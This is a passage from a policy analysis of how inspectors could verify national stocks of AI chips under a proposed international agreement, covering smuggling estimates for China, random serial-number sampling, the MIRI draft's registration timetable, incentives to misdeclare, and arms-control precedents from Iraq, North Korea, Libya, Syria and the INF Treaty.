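Counting vendors gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the estimate from known cases, which it weights more heavily. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

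The combined interval may be too narrow. The researchers averaged random draws from the two estimates, so a high draw from one often offset a low draw from the other, and the low end of the combined interval is higher than the low end of either estimate. Averaging makes sense if the two methods have unrelated errors, but both rely on some of the same cases and newspaper investigations. Treating the estimates as alternatives, either of which could be right, would give an interval from roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

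### How independent the estimates are

CNAS made the first detailed estimate, for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The table compares both estimates with Epoch AI's combined estimate, using the figures in Epoch AI's comparison. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

| Year and source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
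| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

ChinaTalk's total for the whole period is 452,000 H100e, about a third below Epoch AI's. Much of the difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

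ChinaTalk's 2024 figure also seems slightly too high given CNAS's assumptions. ChinaTalk counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, which is why Epoch AI converts nearly the same number of chips into only 103,000 H100e.

The three estimates share sources, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than independent measurements would be. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI takes its 2024 vendor numbers and usual sales per vendor from CNAS. All three rely on much of the same journalism, and both 2025 estimates use the Supermicro case and a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when news of the Supermicro case broke. If that case collapsed in court, both 2025 estimates would probably have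 to come down.

### The gap in Malaysian trade figures

Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or vendors. Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. Juniewicz found a gap in the recorded server trade between Malaysia and China, with one figure at $0.6 billion and the other at $3.8 billion.

Smuggling could explain why the gap runs in this direction. An importer in China has little reason to hide controlled chips from Chinese customs, because selling them there is legal. An exporter in Malaysia has more reason, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical parts before re-export, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers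 with AI chips* (2026). If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia would have recorded no server exports from it, but the buyer's country might have recorded server imports.

If the missing $3.2 billion were all servers like Supermicro's, they would contain about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. That is more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China.

But some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong and a Chinese import from Malaysia. Malaysia may also leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone, or the two customs services may put the same machine under different codes. Import values normally include freight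 and insurance, which export values leave out, but this could account for only a small part of a sixfold difference.

Some of the machines in the gap may not be AI servers, since the customs codes also cover cheap laptops. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* makes this point about Taiwan's rising computer exports to Malaysia in early 2025. Those exports may also have risen for innocent reasons, including a rush to buy before new American rules took effect and the growth of Malaysia's own data centres.

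An analyst could test some of these explanations by counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore along with its exports to China. If the gap mostly disappeared, indirect trade would be the likely cause. The price per server would also help show whether the gap consists of AI servers. But even a well-explained gap would not measure all smuggling, because it misses goods that traders misdescribe both when exporting and when importing, and goods that take other routes.

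### China's total

Smuggling makes a national baseline for China much less certain. Epoch AI puts the computing power that China bought legally or made itself at roughly 1.2 million H100e. The table adds the combined smuggling estimate to that figure.

| Through 2025, in million H100e | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Smuggled | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
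| Total for China | 1.49 | 1.86 | 2.80 |
| Smuggled share of the total | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| World total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The high total is nearly twice the low one, even though the table uses the same figure for legal and domestic chips in both. ChinaTalk estimates that figure at almost 1.4 million H100e, which is itself considerably uncertain. Its figures for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million H100e, close to the median in the table.

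ChinaTalk's headline total of 2.8 million is larger because it includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Renting chips abroad is generally legal under American rules, and an inventory by territory would list those chips under the countries where they are located. The 2.8 million total matches the table's high figure only by coincidence.

An official Chinese figure would help only if officials stated clearly how they measured it. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, where one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the officials measured speed at 16 bits, which fits the table. If they measured it at 8 bits, it equals about 800,000, which is less than China's legal and domestic chips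 alone.

These totals also count chips acquired, and fewer may still be working. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, so some may have failed earlier than usual.

Counting smuggled chips hardly changes the world total, since Nvidia's sales already include them. There are small exceptions. For example, the California indictment includes servers with gaming cards, which counts of AI chips normally leave out.

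Smuggled chips missing from China's account may be counted in another country's. Customs-based estimates place about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or 3.6 million H100e, in countries other than the United States and China. If those estimates included all the smuggled chips, between 8 and 44 per cent of the 3.6 million H100e would be in China. The true share would be somewhat lower, because some smuggled chips left directly from the United States.

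Comparing each transit country's baseline declaration with its recorded net imports could help locate the error. The same subtraction produced the figure of 50,000 missing chips at Megaspeed. Inspectors would have to check warehouses and recent deliveries before treating the difference as smuggling.

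## Checking declared chips and searching for undeclared ones

After Sudland submits its declaration, inspectors can easily check whether Pike Cloud's list of 20,000 chips is correct by examining a random sample. Checking whether Sudland left any chips out of its declaration is harder and takes a wider range of methods.

### How many chips to ask for

Inspectors can draw serial numbers at random from the sealed list and ask Pike Cloud to produce those chips. Suppose k of the N chips on the list are missing because Pike Cloud has moved them to a secret site. A single draw picks a chip that is present with probability 1 − k/N. The probability that n independent draws all pick chips that are present is (1 − k/N)^n. The probability P of catching at least one missing chip is therefore:

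P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed:

n = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − k/N)

The table applies this to Pike Cloud's list. The last column shows how long the missing chips, if all were H100s, would take to reach the level of training that the MIRI draft bans.

| Missing chips | Share of the list | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance | Time to banned level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
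| 1,000 | 5% | 45 | 90 | 12 days |
| 200 | 1% | 230 | 459 | 58 days |
| 16 | 0.08% | 2,878 | 5,755 | 2 years |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. Without repeats, they would need about 2,680 checks to catch 16 missing chips.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. At that pace, six inspectors could check 45 chips in two days and 2,878 in about six months. Checking only serial numbers should be faster, because the proposal's inspectors also read each chip's activity logs and look for tampering.

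The sampled chips have to be spread across many servers. Chips usually leave a site in whole servers, so checking all 48 chips in six servers is little better than checking one chip in each. If 5 per cent of the servers were missing, a random sample of six would include a missing one only 26 per cent of the time.

An owner could also try to avoid detection by spreading the missing chips across many sites. Suppose 50 sites have 20,000 chips each, and 20 are missing from each site, or 1,000 in total. Inspectors would need 2,302 checks at any one site to have a 90 per cent chance of finding that chips are missing there. But if they treat all 50 sites as one pool, the same 2,302 checks, about 46 per site, give them a 90 per cent chance of finding that chips are missing somewhere in the pool. The Chinchilla proposal recommends pooling for this reason.

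Baker applied the same formula to an imagined world with 2.5 billion AI chips, over a hundred times the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025. If a serious violation took 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If it took 100,000 chips, they would have to examine 58,000. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, that would take between 58 and 580 inspectors, whereas the IAEA had 280 in 2021. With only 20 million chips, about 4,600 checks would give the same chance of catching 10,000 missing ones.

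These numbers are manageable because the violations are large. But ten thousand H100s could reach the banned level in little more than a day, so inspectors might want to detect much smaller losses. Detecting a loss of 1,000 chips out of 20 million would take 46,000 checks. Baker's calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise a violation when they check a chip. They can easily tell if a chip is missing, but to tell whether a chip that is present has done forbidden work, they would need an activity log. Today's chips don't keep one in the form the Chinchilla proposal requires.

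Baker recommends holding inspections at random times and on short notice, so that owners don't have time to rearrange the chips. Inspectors would watch the exits of rooms and buildings in case staff moved chips ahead of them. Warehouses would have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that staff couldn't always say a requested chip had just left.

### What a serial number proves

The sampling arithmetic assumes that each serial number belongs to one chip. Makers often burn the number into the chip, according to the Chinchilla proposal. If the number on an inspected chip matches the declared one, that is evidence that the owner still has the chip and hasn't secretly resold it.

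But makers use these numbers to manage stock and warranties, and did not design them for inspecting a government that might cheat. Someone could move a label to another board, and a number read by software passes through a computer that the owner controls. No one seems to have published measurements of how often AI chips' numbers are missing, duplicated or unreadable, or of how hard they are to forge. Scher and colleagues ask for serial numbers only "where available", and the Chinchilla proposal treats an unalterable number as something chip designers still need to secure.

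Inspectors would be unwise to rely on serial numbers alone, because related security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects secret keys, despite its high security certification. They also found that leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lacked a region of silicon reserved for security. This is only indirect evidence about serial numbers.

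Imperfect identification makes sampling more expensive. If inspectors recognise a substitute for a missing chip only with probability d, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − d × k/N)^n

If 1,000 of Pike Cloud's chips were replaced with cheap boards carrying copied numbers, and inspectors had a one-in-two chance of spotting each fake they checked, they would need 91 checks instead of 45. They could improve their odds by timing a calculation on each chip they check, since a cheap board could not match an H100's speed.

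Future chips could prove their identity by using a secret key to sign a random message from the inspector. Copying the printed number would then be useless, although Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip. For existing chips, inspectors could attach their own tamper-evident seals on the first visit. The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year at nuclear sites. Seals can't correct a wrong number in the baseline, but they would let later counts rely less on the makers' labels.

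### Starting from someone else's list

Sampling chips from Pike Cloud's list cannot reveal a chip that was never on it, however large the sample. In the formula, N is the number of declared chips and k is the number of those that are missing. If Sudland keeps another 50,000 undeclared chips in a cave, N and k stay the same, and so does P.

Inspectors can get around this by drawing serial numbers from the vendors' shipping lists and asking each holder to show that the chips are in a declaration. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that foreign inspectors spot-check samples of sales data instead of reading all the records. Suppose the lists contain 20 million chips, of which 200,000 are undeclared. A random sample of 230 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one undeclared chip.

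Interpreting the result is harder. If 2 per cent of the listed chips have broken or changed hands without anyone updating the records, the sample would contain four or five innocent mismatches and only two or three hidden chips. Inspectors would have to trace each mismatch. They could also read the numbers on chips they come across in server rooms and look them up in the declaration.

A vendor's list is little help if the vendor and the hidden buyer answer to the same government, as with chips made entirely in China. Inspectors then have to look for the data centre itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways of doing this and a way to evade each. Infrared satellite images can pick up the heat from a data centre, but its owner could build underground or pump the heat into a lake. Unusual electricity use may reveal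 a large site, unless the site is inside a power plant. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, but buyers could use shell companies.

Trying to hide a data centre can create new risks of exposure. Baker and colleagues point out that a state hiding one under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, which gives more people a chance to talk. Tips have been essential in nuclear inspection. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

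A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors would get access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year, and the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

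### Baker's layers and the chips that already exist

Baker's scheme for verifying chip accounts combines many of these methods so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The table groups the methods by how someone might hide chips and shows whether each group could find chips already hidden on the baseline date.

| Way of hiding chips | Main checks | Can find chips hidden before the baseline? |
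|---|---|---|
| Secret production | Instruments on chipmaking machines, suppliers' sales records, monitored factory exits | No |
| Removal from a declared site or shipment | Random serial-number checks, cameras | No |
| False reports of destruction | Inspectors and cameras at the scrapping plant | No |
| Concealment inside a declared data centre | Counts in server rooms, searches for secret rooms | Yes |
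| An undeclared data centre | Satellites, purchases of data-centre equipment, challenge inspections | Yes |
| Any of these | Informants and interviews | Yes |

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large undeclared holding. At least two would detect chips on their way to a secret site, at least two more would detect them after they arrived, and human sources provide another. He reasons that a chip at an undeclared site must either have been made in secret or have left a declared site.

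That reasoning requires a known starting stock. A chip made before the agreement and left out of the first declaration never passes a monitored factory exit, and its number never comes up in a sample. Only three of the five layers could catch it. Those three are also less dependable, because all the methods that Baker singles out as likely to achieve 90 per cent detection of undeclared holdings are designed to stop chips from reaching a secret site. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that existing chips would be a challenge but that inspectors might verify many of them retroactively.

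### The MIRI timetable

Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips in stages, starting with the largest clusters. An appendix to their draft gives these deadlines, counted from the day the agreement takes effect.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline | Time for a cluster at the lower limit to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
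| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The two-year deadline is hard to reconcile with the treaty text's 120-day limit for registering clusters. The plan may be for owners to report all their clusters within the first few months, and for officials to take up to two years to find owners who had not reported theirs.

The deadlines closely follow the training times in the last column, which suggests that the drafters chose them partly to get clusters registered before they could finish a banned training run. The deadlines achieve this only for clusters near the bottom of each size group. For example, a cluster of 9,000 H100e could reach the banned level in 1.3 days but would have until day 10 to register.

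The appendix also rates how useful each search method would be. These ratings are the drafters' judgments, with no reported trials to support them. The table shows the cluster sizes at which the drafters call a method "very useful".

| Method | For national authorities | For foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | All sizes | All sizes |
| Sales and supply-chain records | 1,000 and above | All sizes |
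| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity monitoring | None | 10,000 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | None |
| Whistleblowers | None | All sizes |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | None |
| Storage and compensation for owners | 16 to 100 | None |
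| Location tracking through firmware | None | None |

National authorities need whistleblowers less than foreign inspectors do, because they can question people and search premises. A whistleblower may be a foreign inspector's only source inside a secret state project. Oddly, the drafters rate sales records for small clusters as more useful to foreign inspectors than to national authorities, although national authorities would have the complete records and foreign inspectors only samples. They rate even inspections as only "somewhat useful" for clusters of 16 H100e.

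### Whether the timetable suits the 2026 stock

The drafters expect the early stages to cover most chips because they believe a few large sites hold the vast majority. They base this belief on a curve fitted to data that Pilz and colleagues collected on AI supercomputers. The stock of chips has since grown several times over, and nobody appears to have published a count of clusters by size for late 2026. The biggest sites probably still hold most of the computing power, given the large new data centres.

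Even so, the first day would be demanding. Officials might have to visit from a few hundred to more than a thousand sites, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's range for data centres above 10 megawatts. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Day 1 is realistic only if governments have already found these sites, as the draft intends, so much of the work in this timetable has to happen before it starts.

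Faster chips make the later stages harder, because a single server with eight Blackwells now exceeds the lower limit of 16 H100e. A rack of 72 Blackwells is about 180 H100e, which puts it in the group due by day 100. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a site with a given computing capacity uses less electricity than one with H100s. The drafters' view that satellites work well for sites as small as 10,000 H100e may therefore be too optimistic for new sites.

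Finding a high percentage of the chips on the first day could still leave a dangerous number unaccounted for. If the world has 50 million H100e and the first stage covers 95 per cent of them, 2.5 million would remain, spread over many smaller clusters. If their owners could link a tenth of these efficiently, they could reach the banned level in little more than an hour. The timetable sets sensible priorities, but its dates have not been shown to match how quickly inspectors can work.

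### What to do with an unaccounted difference

An inspector will eventually find records that disagree with a declaration. Suppose vendors' lists show that Sudland received 60,000 chips, but Sudland declares 54,000. Before alleging concealment, the inspector should look for ordinary causes of the 6,000-chip difference and ask for evidence of each.

| Explanation | Evidence | Chips explained | Still unexplained |
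|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: servers in transit on the baseline date | Shipping papers and delivery receipts | 2,100 | 3,900 |
| Double counting: warranty replacements listed along with the boards they replaced | Return records with both serial numbers | 700 | 3,200 |
| Scrapping: chips destroyed before the baseline date | Destruction certificates | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Misclassification: packages with two dies listed as two chips | Model specifications | 900 | 1,000 |

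Timing is a good explanation to check first because it can produce large gaps without anyone making a mistake. Undelivered or boxed equipment is also one of the innocent explanations for the gap in Megaspeed's stocktake. But a cheater can use any of these explanations as cover, so each needs supporting documents. Reports of scrapped chips deserve particular suspicion because inspectors can no longer examine a chip once it is destroyed. The Chinchilla proposal calls for an investigation whenever one owner reports losing a large number of chips or destroying them beyond recognition.

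Inspectors should compare serial numbers as well as totals. If Sudland had hidden 1,000 chips and accidentally declared another 1,000 twice, the totals would match. With serial numbers, inspectors can also list the 1,000 chips that make up the remaining difference, along with the last recorded holder of each. If those holders are 200 companies, poor record-keeping is the most likely cause. If 900 of the chips went to one reseller that closed a month later, diversion is more plausible.

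Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for findings that remain ambiguous. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious company or site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips. If that failed, they could demand more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, have some computing clusters switched off while they investigated. The MIRI draft would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to explain.

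An inspector could also ask for a complete recount. The IAEA does this at nuclear facilities after some ambiguous findings, although it is slow and expensive. If each inspector can fully examine 1,000 chips a year, Pike Cloud's 20,000 chips would take 20 inspectors a year. Software could read all the serial numbers much faster, but the inspectors would have to trust Pike Cloud's computers to report them accurately.

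## Whether firms and states would declare truthfully

Recounts and searches are slow and expensive, so inspectors need most declarations to be honest. Owners have reasons to understate their holdings, to overstate them and to report them accurately. Which reason is strongest depends partly on how governments later use the figures.

### Reasons to misstate and reasons to be accurate

A state might understate its stock to keep a reserve of chips for training models after a limit took effect. It might also leave out military or intelligence sites, even if it meant to obey the limit. Private owners might understate theirs to avoid admitting a crime.

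Smuggling can produce two false declarations. Suppose a cloud company in a transit country has smuggled 1,000 chips to a buyer in China. The company might still declare the chips to hide the sale, and the buyer might omit them to protect its supplier.

Companies have a reason to overstate their chip stocks if they want to impress investors, as do governments that want to look advanced. Overstating can also benefit a party if a later agreement cuts every party's stock by the same percentage, because a higher starting figure lets it keep more chips after the cut.

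The main reason to declare accurately is fear of exposure. A company can't easily hide a data centre from its own technicians, lenders and suppliers, and it may face prosecution for lying to a regulator. A government may also want its rival's figures badly enough to give its own.

Access to new chips could matter even more. Suppose Norland has 10,000 chips, and its computing power would grow 2.6-fold in a year, the world's recent pace, which is equivalent to adding 16,000 chips. If sellers cut off any state caught lying, hiding 2,000 chips would be worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught was below one in eight. The threat of a cutoff is much weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips.

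### How the later rule changes the lie

Norland's best lie depends on the rule it expects. The table shows how many chips it would actually keep under three possible rules, if inspectors checked only that its declared stock stayed under the ceiling.

| Norland declares | Ceiling of 9,000 chips | Ceiling of 80% of its declaration | Ceiling of 40% of its declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (hides 2,000) | 10,000 | 8,400 | 5,200 |
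| 10,000 (the truth) | 9,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 12,000 (invents 2,000) | 9,000 | 9,600 | 4,800 |

Under a fixed ceiling, Norland gains by hiding chips and gets nothing from inventing them. Under a percentage cut, both lies pay:

gain from hiding chips = chips hidden × share cut

gain from inventing chips = chips invented × share kept

Inventing chips therefore pays better when the cut is less than half, and hiding them pays better when it is more than half.

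Inspectors can detect invented chips fairly easily. If Norland declares 12,000 chips and has 10,000, a random sample of 13 has a 90 per cent chance of including one that doesn't exist. Negotiators can also remove the incentive to invent chips by requiring proof of destruction for every chip in the cut. Norland would then have to destroy 2,400 real chips to get from 12,000 to 9,600. That would leave it with 7,600, fewer than if it had told the truth. Neither sampling nor proof of destruction works against hidden chips.

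A limit based on a rival's stock can give both sides a reason to understate. John Moolenaar, chairman of a US congressional committee on competition with China, proposed in a letter holding China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). If the United States had 72 per cent of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, China's allowance would have been 1.44 million. China probably had about 1.86 million, including smuggled chips, or 420,000 too many. Declaring only the 1.2 million it had bought legally or made itself would have left it room for 240,000 more. The United States could have tightened the limit by understating its own stock, since every ten H100e it left out would have lowered China's allowance by one. Moolenaar proposed that American intelligence agencies estimate China's total, so that the limit would not rely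 on China's word.

### Five first declarations

Arms control offers several tests of what states do when they first have to declare a stock.

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its banned weapons and related factories. On 18 April, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme, according to the *Chronology of Main Events* by UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq. It also denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons (Thorne, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, 1992). Nine days later, it admitted to having some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about.

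The biggest omission from Iraq's declaration was a secret programme to enrich uranium. In May, inspectors noticed that a site where Iraq claimed to make transformers had needed an enormous supply of electricity. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the inspectors had left. The discs were magnets for enrichment machines. In June, two inspectors climbed a water tower outside a military camp and saw a convoy driving away through a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment.

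On 7 July, 80 days after its first declaration, Iraq listed three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. This list was incomplete too. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq continued to conceal work on centrifuges and weapon design. It did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how inspectors tested this. Plutonium produces americium as it ages, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified it. Swabs from the plant pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the declared plutonium, which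 suggested that the plant had processed other fuel.

These inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, two months after the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency then asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong but could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. Thirty years after the declaration, the IAEA (2022) still had not verified it.

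When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 23 tonnes of mustard gas, one disused production plant and two storage sites, but no filled munitions. *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004), from the OPCW, which enforces the convention, called the declaration complete on the day it arrived. On 1 November 2011, after rebels had overthrown Muammar Qaddafi, the new authorities reported more suspected chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. OPCW inspectors confirmed that the find included undeclared mustard gas and chemical munitions, mainly artillery shells. The undeclared weapons were in the same depot as declared mustard gas, yet the omission took more than seven and a half years to come out.

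In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, all of which it or other countries later destroyed under inspection. By 2014 inspectors had doubts about the declaration, and they eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. Only seven had been settled when the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) appeared. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme.

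Inspectors got much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. They found a large cache of undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type that killed an estimated 1,400 people in 2013 (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that even a cooperative government can make a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes have hit the old stockpiles.

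The American-Soviet missile exchange under the 1987 INF Treaty went much better. According to Reason's *Trust But Verify*, American agencies had previously disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had one SS-20 missile per launcher or as many as five. The exchange gave inspectors a list they could check. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019).

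The exchange had one notable gap. In October 1989 the Soviet government said it had destroyed all its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty also banned. The following March, East Germany announced that it was destroying some of its own. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde 1990) describes how the United States then learned that Moscow had also given SS-23s to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet government argued that it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and that the three countries were not parties to it. *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (Arms Control Association 1997) reports that American officials accused Moscow of bad faith.

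A government could do the same with AI chips by transferring them to a company in a friendly country just before the baseline date. If that country stayed outside the agreement, nobody would have to declare them. Listing foreign owners and recent transfers would help only if the seller's government also had to report what it had sent abroad.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often states lie. Honest declarations attract little attention, and South Africa's nuclear declaration is one of the few to become well known for holding up. Successful lies are missing from the record altogether. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but some failures may have gone undetected.

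The way the omissions came to light suggests how long others could last.

| Declaration | First clear sign of an omission | Delay | Political change beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Photographs and inspections | About 2 months | Defeat in the Gulf War |
| North Korea | Plutonium samples | About 2 months | None |
| INF Treaty | East German announcement | Over 2 years | End of one-party rule in East Germany |
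| Libya | New government's report | Over 7 years | Overthrow of Qaddafi |
| Syria | Inspectors' early doubts | About 1 year | None at first; undeclared weapons found after Assad fell |

Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration without a war or a revolution, but only because plutonium retains chemical evidence of its past, and chips have nothing comparable. If Libya is the better precedent, a stable government could keep a stock of chips secret until they wore out.

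The Soviet Union's collapse is stronger evidence for the SS-20 figures than the inspections were. Inspectors saw only the missiles that the Soviet Union showed them. After the collapse, its bases and staff passed to several new governments, some of them hostile to Moscow, and no hidden stock of SS-20s is known to have turned up.

All five examples also come from agreements that banned the undeclared items or strictly controlled them. When the limit is zero, a party gains nothing by declaring weapons it doesn't have, so these cases provide almost no evidence about overstatement. The temptation to hide chips is probably also weaker than these cases suggest, because under the MIRI draft owners can still use declared chips for permitted work and earn money from them, without having to conceal them.

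### What the companies disclose

Chip companies publish what investors need and keep most of the rest private, including prices and delivery addresses. They already give auditors and tax officials records that they would never publish, so keeping information from the public isn't evidence that they would lie to a regulator.

Companies have a mixed record on reporting duties. In May 2023 Microsoft suggested that governments license the data centres used for the most capable AI models and make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Nvidia has been more hostile to controls on its products. In August 2025 it published a statement against building kill switches or back doors into chips, though a chip owner could file an honest declaration without either.

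The United States came close to requiring a partial count. An October 2023 executive order directed companies to report the location and capacity of very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports for clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if the reports had gone ahead, they would have provided little information about most sites because the threshold was so high.

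### China's objections and America's secrets

Chinese officials have treated American chip tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, after American legislators called for tracking features in exported chips. Moolenaar's letter cites a Bloomberg report from the following week that China was drawing "red lines" on tracking.

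That hostility doesn't rule out a mutual inventory. A location tracker in an American chip would give information only to the United States, and Chinese officials may fear that it could do more than report a location. In an exchange of declarations, Beijing would also learn what chips the United States had. But China has historically been secretive about its strategic stocks and has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal.

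The United States also has secrets to protect. Its additional protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance from declaration and inspection. It has this exemption partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-armed state. If it claimed the same exemption for AI chips, China would presumably claim one too, and the baseline would omit the sites that each side most wanted to know about.

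As a partial remedy, each state could declare one total for all its secret sites. Its rival could then subtract that total, and the chips at declared sites, from vendors' sales to the country. If the declarations were accurate, the remainder should be small. This check would work better for the United States, which buys most of its chips from companies with public accounts, than for China.

### Whether declarations create a target list

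Critics worry that declarations would show enemies which buildings to bomb or hack, and competitors who was buying what. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Even Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

One reply is that satellites can already find large data centres, so hiding their addresses protects little. Baker also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

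The INF Treaty is a weaker precedent than it sounds. Both sides were going to destroy the missiles they listed, so that part of the list soon lost its military value, whereas data centres would stay in use. Baker himself expects states to accept less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they currently treat AI security as a lower priority, though he thinks this could change.

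Commercial secrets are easier to protect because they go out of date. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, a company's year-old total is less than 40 per cent of its current total. A government could therefore collect full details immediately but publish only totals, a year later. Sealed declarations would also help. These measures would probably satisfy most cloud companies, but an army that doesn't want to admit a site exists would still object.

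### Declaring before there is a limit

Owners may be somewhat more honest if the count takes place before any limit exists. An owner who doesn't know the later rule can't tell whether declaring chips it doesn't have would help. Hiding chips helps under every rule in the table, but the benefit shrinks if the limit is years away, because chips wear out. A state that expects a limit in 2032 has little reason to risk its supply by hiding chips that may be scrap by then.

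The SS-23 transfers show the danger of waiting to take a baseline until a limit is close. The Soviet Union moved those missiles before it signed the treaty, and the treaty's data described its forces as of only five weeks before the signing. If negotiators announce a baseline date months ahead, owners could likewise move chips before they are counted. Choosing a date that has already passed would prevent this, provided that sellers' records still show who had the chips then.

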